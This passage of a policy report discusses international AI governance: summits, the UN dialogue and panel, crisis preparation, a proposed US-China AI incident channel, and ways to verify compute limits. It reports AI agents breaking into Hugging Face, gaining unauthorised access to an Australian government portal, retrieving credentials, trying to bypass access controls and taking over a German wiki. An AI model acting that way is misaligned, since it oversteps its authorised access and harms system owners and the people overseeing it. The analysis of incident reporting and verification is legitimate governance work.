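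They prefer a small team because an independent secretariat costs more, takes long negotiations to create and may not be neutral. Members' trust in the secretariat would depend on which organisation housed it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, already supports the G20, but China does not belong to the OECD. A small team could start with little money and grow if governments found it useful.

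Some of the study's contributors were judging their own work when they called the first two summits successful. Henry de Zoete, one of its main authors, had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley Park and was a lead negotiator for Seoul. The study's proposal for joint planning might not have kept the Paris summit focused on safety. South Korea, France and India would have planned it together, but two of them wanted a broader summit, and Velasco and colleagues would leave each host the final say over its summit's results. The committee of core countries would have been a stronger check if its members cared more about continuity than France did.

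The network of safety institutes is the nearest thing to a lasting technical staff. Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to build it. Its members now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. Members ran three joint testing exercises in the first year. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers checked how Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, handled academic questions and several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text. Singapore and Japan led the second, which covered two open-weight models in ten languages and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. The third tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

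Apart from the cyber tests, the exercises covered modest subjects, and they did not include biological weapons. But the testers learned how much small differences in set-up change a result, which governments need to know before they argue over whose test is right. They also kept working together after the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute. People with a shared technical task can apparently keep working together through a political shift that would have ended a ministers' forum.

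### How often to meet

The first four summits were about six, nine and then twelve months apart. Velasco and colleagues thought six months was too short without a permanent staff, because officials would have little new to report and smaller countries could not keep up. A year is easier to manage but leaves long gaps. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the New Delhi summit had taken place five months earlier and the next was not due until 2027. Governments improvised, with the Nordic appeal in September, an online leaders' meeting in October and Macron's remote meeting with companies in November. An interim session scheduled in advance could have brought ministers and testing staff together sooner, with an agenda prepared by experts.

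The UN Global Dialogue is shorter and has a less certain future. It meets for two days a year alongside another event. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised pointed out that the General Assembly has so far mandated no session after the New York one, while the UN's scientific panel has a three-year term. Governments have little reason to assign good people to a forum that may soon end.

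### Consensus, signatures and summaries

Under a consensus rule, one objection can block a text, as the UN's cyber experts found in 2017. An opt-in text avoids this problem because the host publishes it and each government decides whether to sign. A chair can also write a summary in his or her own name, which doesn't need the participants' agreement or commit them to anything.

The AI summits have used opt-in texts, with mixed results. In Paris, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. A consensus rule would have forced France to rewrite the declaration or abandon it. The opt-in rule let about 60 countries go ahead, but without the country where most frontier developers are based. A year later, the United States and China both signed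 a text in New Delhi that relied on voluntary initiatives. A long list of signatures may therefore show only that the text committed its signatories to little. The opt-in method worked better in Seoul, where the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' commitments on frontier models even though China did not sign the ministers' statement.

A host could try to protect an opt-in text by making it take effect only once certain countries have joined. This reassures governments that don't want to be bound alone, but it gives each named country a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests lists 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect. Several never have, so it is still not in force thirty years later.

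The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue through resolution 79/325 and chose summaries as its output. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format" in which governments, companies, scientists and civil society exchange practices and discuss scientific evidence. The UN gave it no new money from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff.

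The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that a universal forum may not concentrate on frontier risks. Safety was one of four themes on the Geneva agenda. An American official attended and spoke about adopting AI and economic growth. The session's main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes it as a way to link existing initiatives and help countries develop shared safety baselines. Some participants in the later expert meeting saw a first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, but others found the discussion abstract.

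Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University, had asked for more, proposing that the Dialogue produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Governments would spend six months agreeing on its scope, a year exploring the subjects with the scientific panel's help, and six months turning the results into a text for the General Assembly. A light secretariat would keep records and coordinate. They also warned against two days of scripted national statements and proposed short, moderated exchanges on a few questions, so that delegates could talk freely, as they can when nothing is being negotiated.

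The advice on format would cost almost nothing to follow, and the chairs could still adopt more of it for the New York session, since the Geneva session relied heavily on plenaries. The roadmap is less realistic because it would require a "negotiating text" from a forum that the General Assembly designed not to negotiate, and a staff that nobody has funded. Oweke describes a slower official route, in which the chairs' summaries will feed into consultations among governments, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue. He expects the review between October 2027 and August 2028, though Tanner and colleagues link it to the May session in New York. After the review, governments could allow the Dialogue to negotiate, or they could close it.

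### Who approves the science

A forum also has to decide how much control governments have over the evidence. The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review published research and write long reports. Representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). But governments find it hard to disown findings they have approved, and their officials learn the science while arguing over it. Critics say the search for compromise has made some of the IPCC's predictions too optimistic.

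The defence adviser writing in The Indian Express wants an IPCC-style body to establish shared facts about AI, but the IPCC's procedure would be as slow as the consensus talks the adviser criticises. The UN panel's first report estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double eight to fifteen times in a five-year assessment cycle.

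At the other extreme, Bengio had full editorial control as chair of the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment or record a dissent. The Irish representative dissented because he or she found the general tone too negative. The team finished an interim version in about six months. But Britain alone had set the procedure, and most of the few dozen countries involved were rich.

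Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports because they thought one process could not be both fast and politically accepted. Governments would help write a broad UN report over several years, while independent scientists would write a yearly one on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a UN report by scientists alone might weaken the focus on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

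The experts on the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity, and governments have no line-by-line vote on what they write. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, and they presented their first report in Geneva that July. A body that followed the IPCC's procedure could not have worked so fast. The report covered seven fields, from security to child safety. Tanner and colleagues say that the co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising the evidence.

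This was probably the right choice for frontier AI, where an old report is of little use. The drawback is that the US government can ignore the findings, since it approved neither the text nor the authors. Governments could get some of the benefits of the IPCC's process if each replied publicly to the report, saying which findings it accepts and why it rejects the others. That would add weeks to the process, and governments would not have to agree on any wording. Bengio's role in both reports makes them easier to coordinate, but it also means they are not independent checks, and sceptics who distrust him may distrust both.

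### Having a text ready for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that better-designed summits can solve the main problem, which is that the United States and China put national advantage first, middle powers want access to the technology, and international bodies cannot enforce anything. They argue that governments may not act together quickly until an AI disaster makes inaction untenable. In a crisis, leaders have less time and opponents find it harder to block a decision. What governments then agree on depends heavily on what they have already prepared.

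Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. All the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. The G20 became the main forum for economic policy, and the Financial Stability Board grew out of an existing body. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules but were still affected by them. COVID-19 did more harm and produced less cooperation, as governments acted separately despite the efforts of the World Health Organization (WHO) to coordinate them. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak.

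The third case, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, is weaker evidence than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest. The malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reformed its response to cyber emergencies afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack also helped clarify which targets states should leave alone, but governments had agreed on those norms in 2015. The shared harm did not bring diplomats together either, as the next round of UN cyber talks collapsed only weeks after the attack.

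Governments can also act without a catastrophe. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former G20 negotiator cites the International Energy Agency, which states created quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, but also the Financial Action Task Force, which they founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, a more chronic problem. The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of the argument that crises prompt governments to act. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel about ten weeks later, but they were already planning AI talks within days of the attack, so the attack may have helped without being the cause.

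Preparation is still worthwhile because much of it would be useful even without a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft modular agreements in advance, including red lines for unacceptable risks. They recommend giving safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, triggered by conditions agreed beforehand, and investing in technical ways to shut down a model or distribute a fix. They also want people ready to explain a crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong country.

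A dialogue on frontier AI could keep a smaller set of these things in a drawer:

- a draft joint statement and a short draft agreement, with blanks for the facts
- a rule that any two members can call an emergency session within 48 hours
- a list of testing bodies whose first technical assessment members will at least read
- a way for affected countries outside the forum to take part

Members could also arrange for existing bodies to act before diplomats have agreed on anything. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. It also argues that treaty drafters can leave enforcement and cost-sharing until governments are ready to approve the treaty. That would make drafting possible now, when Washington and Beijing would reject almost any binding clause. But in a crisis, leaders may hurry to sign the draft with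 those parts still missing, and would then have few commitments to hold one another to afterward.

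## Setting up an incident channel

A text prepared for a crisis is useful only if governments learn of the crisis in time. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other, but in mid-November EconoTimes found nothing in public materials about which incidents to report or what to do after an alert. Without such a channel, warnings can travel slowly even between allies. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government system, the news took more than five weeks to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

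### From the company to the foreign government

Developers often know about an incident before any government does, so a channel has to start with a requirement that companies report incidents to authorities in their own country. Paul Triolo told VOA that the United States and China both need this requirement before they can agree on when to notify each other. According to GCSP, California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including stolen weights and loss of control, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them about 72 hours to report. But those reports go to state agencies, which don't conduct foreign policy. China also requires companies to report serious incidents quickly.

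Voluntary reporting has a gap for the incidents foreign governments most need to know about. In September OpenAI promised to publish simple cases of misbehaviour by its models within six business days and slightly harder ones within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no deadline for complex cases, particularly those that affect outsiders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported that the company said the Hugging Face attack would have been one of these.

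Governments then need to define which incidents the channel covers. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes defining an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable.

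The specialists VOA interviewed had different thresholds in mind for how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and wanted both leaders to be told quickly of anything affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, at the September talks, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

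Triolo's threshold is the easiest to apply quickly, because it usually takes an engineer much less time to tell that an agent got in than it takes anyone to work out the damage. A threshold based on harm would produce fewer and more important warnings, but they would come later.

Each side also has to name an office that answers at any hour. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within an existing AI safety institute. A deadline for sending a notice keeps that office, and the company involved, from waiting until they understand everything. OpenAI attributed its delay in telling Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If the deadline is short, a notice can require only facts the sender will have early.

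Triolo believes that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect what they share. A notice can reveal how capable a model is, and it can help prosecutors. Australia set up a taskforce that is considering, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. The receiving government may worry more about publicity. An Australian security official wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Both governments could promise to use notices only to protect systems and to agree on when to publish. Neither could check that the other's intelligence services had kept the promise, so senders should leave out anything they would not want a rival to study.

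### The IAPS designs

Finally, a channel needs a review after each incident. In another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren make such reviews one of four functions of a standing US-China dialogue, along with shared definitions, routine exchanges of information, and procedures for notification. A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity staff. The two governments would introduce this structure in phases, and existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world.

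The proposed format is based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. China suspended those meetings in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. A dialogue built the same way might therefore recover from a political crisis, but the two governments could not count on it during one.

Karson and Koh want the line to carry only technical facts, with voluntary notices. Deliberate attacks by states and disputes over blame would be handled elsewhere. As one option, the State Department would host the American end with technical support from CAISI, while China's foreign ministry worked with the Cyberspace Administration. The State Department already exchanges arms control notifications with other governments through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. But Karson and Koh wrote before the September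 talks. The Treasury led those talks for the United States, so Bessent would have to hand the line to another department or build an office for it.

They prefer civilian hosts because military channels are especially exposed to politics. Calls on the existing defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice, and China left it unused during the Pelosi visit and the 2023 balloon incident. Civilian status would help only a little, though, since China suspended civilian talks over the Pelosi visit too. Their advice to use the line regularly for non-emergency messages is probably more valuable. If one side stopped answering routine messages, the other would at least find out before it needed to send an urgent one.

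### Three precedents

| Agreement | What triggers a message | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 | A "time of emergency", which the text leaves undefined | The head of government, through operators on duty day and night |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Collisions and other incidents between the two sides' ships and aircraft | The other navy, through its attaché |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | A contact point in each state, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

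Leaders first used the 1963 hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, which involved no nuclear incident. They could use it without a threshold because a president can decide for himself that something is an emergency. A column in The Tribune gives a slightly different account, arguing that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and that without a threshold nobody knows when to use a hotline.

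The column is right that a duty officer at a technical agency has less freedom. If he calls Beijing, he admits that an American system has failed and his superiors may ask why he did it, while saying nothing breaks no rule. OpenAI's staff made a similar choice in the Medicare case. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that they had treated the breach as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. An agreed threshold would make silence a breach of the rule, and it would make a call less alarming to receive because the caller would only be following the rule.

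But a threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. Karson and Koh report that China did not pick up when Washington called after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the collision near Hainan Island in 2001. Officials in Beijing knew that both events were serious.

The 1972 agreement dealt with a more routine problem. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing one another at sea, and the agreement gave their crews rules and signals to avoid collisions. The two navies also met every year to review incidents, even during the tensions of the early 1980s. Naval officers could discuss a near miss as professionals without first settling their governments' political differences. AI testers might be able to do the same, although an AI company may not know which systems its agent has reached, whereas a ship's captain can see the other ship.

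The 1986 convention is the closest model for an AI channel because effects across a border trigger the duty to notify, regardless of fault. It lists what a notice must contain, lets the sender mark details as confidential and obliges states to answer requests for more information. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster. But states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement would probably leave out military systems in the same way.

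### A specimen rule and the Medicare case

The rule below is illustrative, and no government has adopted it.

> If a company learns that one of its AI agents has gained unauthorised access to a computer system in another country, it tells its own government within 24 hours. That government notifies the other country's designated office within 72 hours of the company's discovery. The notice identifies the system and states when the agent gained access, what it read or changed, whether it is still active, how to contain it and whom to call. The notifying government corrects the notice as it learns more.

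In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, on 18 June California time (early on 19 June in Australia). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to the company's email of 10 September. Under the rule, the count starts when OpenAI learned of the access, which the company says was in mid-August. According to Information Age, documents released in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

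| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 55 |
| 15 August | The specimen deadline passes | 58 |
| 1 September | Sam Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister | 75 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 15 September | Australia's signals intelligence agency learns of the incident | 89 |
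| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after learning of the incident to tell Australia, and missed the specimen deadline by 26 days. It may have known earlier. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing The Guardian, reports that the company had known for almost a month when Altman met the deputy prime minister, and that critics faulted it for not raising the matter at the meeting.

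A 72-hour limit for reporting is realistic. Kwon said that OpenAI had since told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, because it now monitors models in real time during tests. But three days can be far too long in an emergency. The Soviet Union would have met a 72-hour deadline for Chernobyl, since it announced the accident about 68 hours after the explosion, once Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. If an agent is still active, the sender should call immediately.

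The case also supports having a named office. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in a mailbox for public tips, and Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. A call from one government's duty officer to another's could have started the checks on the first day.

The first notice also needed correcting. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the company later said the agent had retrieved some, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Both accounts said the agent had seen no patient records.

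### Hugging Face, and what the rule misses

The rule probably doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack. Both companies are American, so the US would have to notify another government only if the agents had entered a machine abroad. Yet developers and users in many countries, including China, share models through the platform. If the agents had tampered with those models, the damage could have spread worldwide even though the incident counted as domestic. Governments could close this gap by agreeing on a short list of platforms that people everywhere depend on and treating a breach of any of them as international. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* mentions an intrusion into RubyGems, a software repository that could also be on the list.

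The same article describes a harder case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. The company did not disclose this because it did not consider it a security incident. OpenAI also complained that nobody had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the company had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If companies decide what "unauthorised access" means, they can keep awkward cases out of the channel. They should have to report borderline cases to their own governments and let officials decide.

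The rule also favours companies that don't look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. If a company never searched its logs, its reporting deadline would never start, so the domestic duty to report has to include a duty to monitor. The rule doesn't cover criminals who run an open-weight model on their own hardware, or thieves who copy a model's weights, so those cases need separate triggers.

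A lower threshold would catch more incidents, but it could soon make the channel useless. OpenAI told Australia about activity involving four public bodies. At one of them, an institute that publishes health statistics, the agents tried to bypass access controls and failed, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public already. If governments had to report failed attempts, and one run in a million included an attempt on a foreign system, every billion runs would produce a thousand notices, most of them trivial. Serious notices could then be delayed. According to Tom's Hardware, this happened with the Services Australia mailbox, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day, so a true report waited with everything else.

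Lesser events could go into a monthly summary, which would also give the two offices something routine to exchange. In a presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, the industry body Frontier Model Forum similarly separates incident reporting from sharing information about weaknesses and threats.

### From two governments to many

A line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. If every pair of UN members had its own line, there would be 18,528 lines. But most countries have no frontier developer, and 383 lines would connect the United States and China with each other and with every other member. Governments could use fewer lines by passing warnings from one partner to the next, but each step would add delay, and countries with few partners would be warned last.

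Sending every notice to all members would be fairer, but it would also tell attackers about a vulnerable system before its owner had repaired it. Governments would therefore probably send vaguer notices or fewer of them.

A hub needs only one communication line per member, but it would collect a list of weaknesses in its members' systems, which would make it a target for spies. Under the 1986 convention, a state can notify the countries at risk directly while the IAEA informs the rest. A similar compromise could work for AI, with the full notice going directly to the affected government and the hub sending everyone a short summary once the owner had repaired the system.

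Washington may refuse to take part in a hub. Stan reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An office that only kept a list of contacts and forwarded messages would set no rules, which might make it easier to accept. Countries outside the US-China channel can also require foreign AI companies to notify them directly as a condition of doing business. Australia could include this requirement in the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027.

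## Verification: what can be checked, and when it is needed

After OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, Australian officials could look for traces of it on their own computers. A promise not to train a model above a certain size is harder for a foreign government to check, because the computers used for training are abroad and may be inside a guarded building.

### Matching the proof to the aim

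Of the five aims a dialogue might have, an exchange of views needs no verification. If one side exaggerates how carefully it tests its models, the other learns something false but has given up nothing in return. Warnings of incidents need little verification, since the affected government can usually look for the damage itself. Common standards need auditors who can confirm that companies ran the tests they report.

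Shared testing needs results that a second team can repeat. The safety institutes found this hard in their joint tests, even with a public model. With a closed model, the testers also need to know that they have the same model the company sells. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a possible solution, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The tester could then confirm that the weights in the test match the weights in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would keep out a determined government.

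Verifying limits on development requires evidence that can convince officials who distrust a rival and will assume that it has faked anything reassuring. Scher and Thiergart therefore imagine a government that spends billions of dollars on cheating, and they want checks that would make a forbidden training run take at least a hundred times as long. The evidence must also be good enough to clear a government that has kept its word, because a false accusation could end an agreement just as a real violation could.

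### The main methods

Scher and Thiergart surveyed the available methods in November 2024. The estimates of readiness below are mostly theirs and assume strong political support.

| Method | What it shows | What it reveals of secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a government admits to having | Where its data centres are and how large | Usable now |
| Chip register | Who owns each AI chip and where it should be | The country's total computing power | Under a year to set up |
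| Inspection of data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | The layout and security of the site | Under a year; joint monitoring of the gates, under two |
| Monitoring of computing use | Whether chips are training a large model | Very little, or the model's own code, depending on the technique | Network limits fairly soon; other techniques need research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects, including research that needs few chips | Trade secrets and the informant's identity | Usable now, if governments protect those who talk |
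| Intelligence | Large building projects and their power supply | The watcher's sources, if it publishes its evidence | Already in use |

Declarations give the other verification methods claims to test. A government lists its data centres and the AI chips in each, and a register then records each chip's owner, location and any later sale or move. New chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

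Inspectors can compare the register with what is in the building without looking at every chip. Suppose a site has declared 10,000 chips and 5 percent are missing. An inspector who checks 60 entries at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. If only 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs about 300 checks for the same chance. Cameras and guards at the gates can show that chips stay in place between visits. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles similarly let inspectors weigh large vehicles as they left a former missile plant and X-ray some of them. These methods can't find a site that the government never declared.

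Counting chips also shows only how much computing a country could do. The same chips can be used to run an existing model for customers or to train a new one, so inspectors need to tell these uses apart. In one technique, the operator keeps a log of every job, and inspectors repeat parts of some jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the operator has accounted for those hours of computing. Once enough hours are accounted for, the rest are too few for a large undeclared training run. This would be strong evidence that no such run took place, but inspectors need the model's code and weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

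Limits on networks reveal much less, because inspectors would have to see the cables and network equipment but not the code. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, but answering questions in text does not. Inspectors could therefore let groups of perhaps 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon, but it would hinder permitted work with images and video, and new training methods could make it less reliable.

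Engineers could also put a small secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could record or restrict what the chip does and pass on only what an agreement requires. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Each side would first have to be confident that the other had not hidden a weakness in the design. A simpler device would make a chip answer signals from servers around the world. A reply takes longer from farther away, so the delays show roughly where the chip is. Scher and Thiergart expected this device to take two to four years.

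Interviews can uncover research that uses too few chips to show up in a chip register. Only hundreds or thousands of people have the skills for frontier work, so inspectors could talk to a useful share of them. But anyone who tells foreigners about a secret state project risks prison, whether in the United States or China. American courts and newspapers give whistleblowers some protection that they would not have in China, so Beijing would probably learn more from interviews than Washington would.

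Governments can gather intelligence on each other without permission. Satellite images can show a large data centre under construction, though they may not show whether it will hold AI chips. SALT I protected this kind of observation, and an AI agreement could do the same. But a government that wants to accuse another on secret evidence must either reveal how it got the evidence or ask others to take its word.

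Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector inside a data centre today can do much of what secure chips might do remotely in a few years. Governments can therefore have verification soon if they accept intrusive inspections, or wait for less intrusive methods. American and Chinese security services would probably accept only the less intrusive methods at their most important sites, so verified limits may have to wait until the technology is ready, even if both presidents wanted them.

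### A worked example: 10²⁴ operations and 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until they know how to control it. Its technical governance team has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

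The proposal's other main limit is on hardware. Any connected set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

The two limits fit together because computing takes time:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second for each chip)

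If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and would need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume less precise arithmetic, which lets each chip perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Larger clusters would have inspectors on site, and the largest permitted unregistered cluster would have to run for years to break the training limit on either assumption.

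This works only if governments can find unregistered clusters. The next table uses the faster speed and assumes that doubling the chips halves the time. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard it is to find a cluster of each size.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 4 months | Hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
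| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore pass the limit in under two weeks, and nobody is sure that a foreign government would notice. The draft relies on each country to search its own territory, using sales records, compulsory reporting and the police. That should work against companies and criminals, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it works much less well if the government itself is cheating. For that case they add foreign intelligence, interviews and inspections at short notice.

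Better algorithms weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 16 chips two years to train today would take them eight months with next year's methods, less than three months a year later and about four weeks the year after that. To preserve the original two-year delay, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to five, then to two, and in the third year to less than one, which would mean regulating single chips. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

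For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This ban is the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations, but they concede that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to do some of the research.

The training limit is also very low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about six times as much computing as the limit allows to train Kimi K2.5, and that xAI used about 500 times as much for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to allow for better algorithms and because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do. But it would rule out most recent frontier models, so both governments would have to give up something their companies already sell. Scher and colleagues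 accept that there is no political will for this yet.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under these checks, called safeguards, a state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors then take measurements, compare them with the state's accounts, and install seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed. Scher and colleagues quote the agency's count of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

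Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the International Atomic Energy Agency works with "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which someone might make a bomb. These are 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency also tries to discover a loss before anyone could use the material. Separated plutonium could be in a weapon within weeks, so the agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within about a month. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before it could be used in a weapon.

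The MIRI draft follows similar reasoning, with 16 chips as the quantity and two years as the delay. The IAEA has used the same 8 kilograms for decades, even though some physicists think a bomb needs less, but an agency that counted chips would have to change its figure every year or so. Each change would reopen the argument about what the figure should be.

Safeguards also had a serious gap, because for a long time inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. States choose whether to accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

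The legal duty to accept safeguards comes mainly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to get them and to open all their nuclear material to the IAEA. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats countries unequally. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament, and they let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. India, which considers this discriminatory, never joined, and neither did Pakistan or Israel. North Korea joined and then left. All four now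 have nuclear weapons. Still, most countries have accepted these terms for more than half a century, partly because the treaty reassures them that their neighbours aren't building nuclear weapons, and partly because many have a nuclear-armed ally.

### Versions for AI

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes AI counterparts to the IAEA and the NPT in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). An International AI Agency would spread the benefits of AI and check that each country regulates its frontier developers properly. It would grow out of the network of safety institutes and the AI summits, starting with tests of models and only later trying out inspections of data centres. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the counterpart to the NPT, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules.

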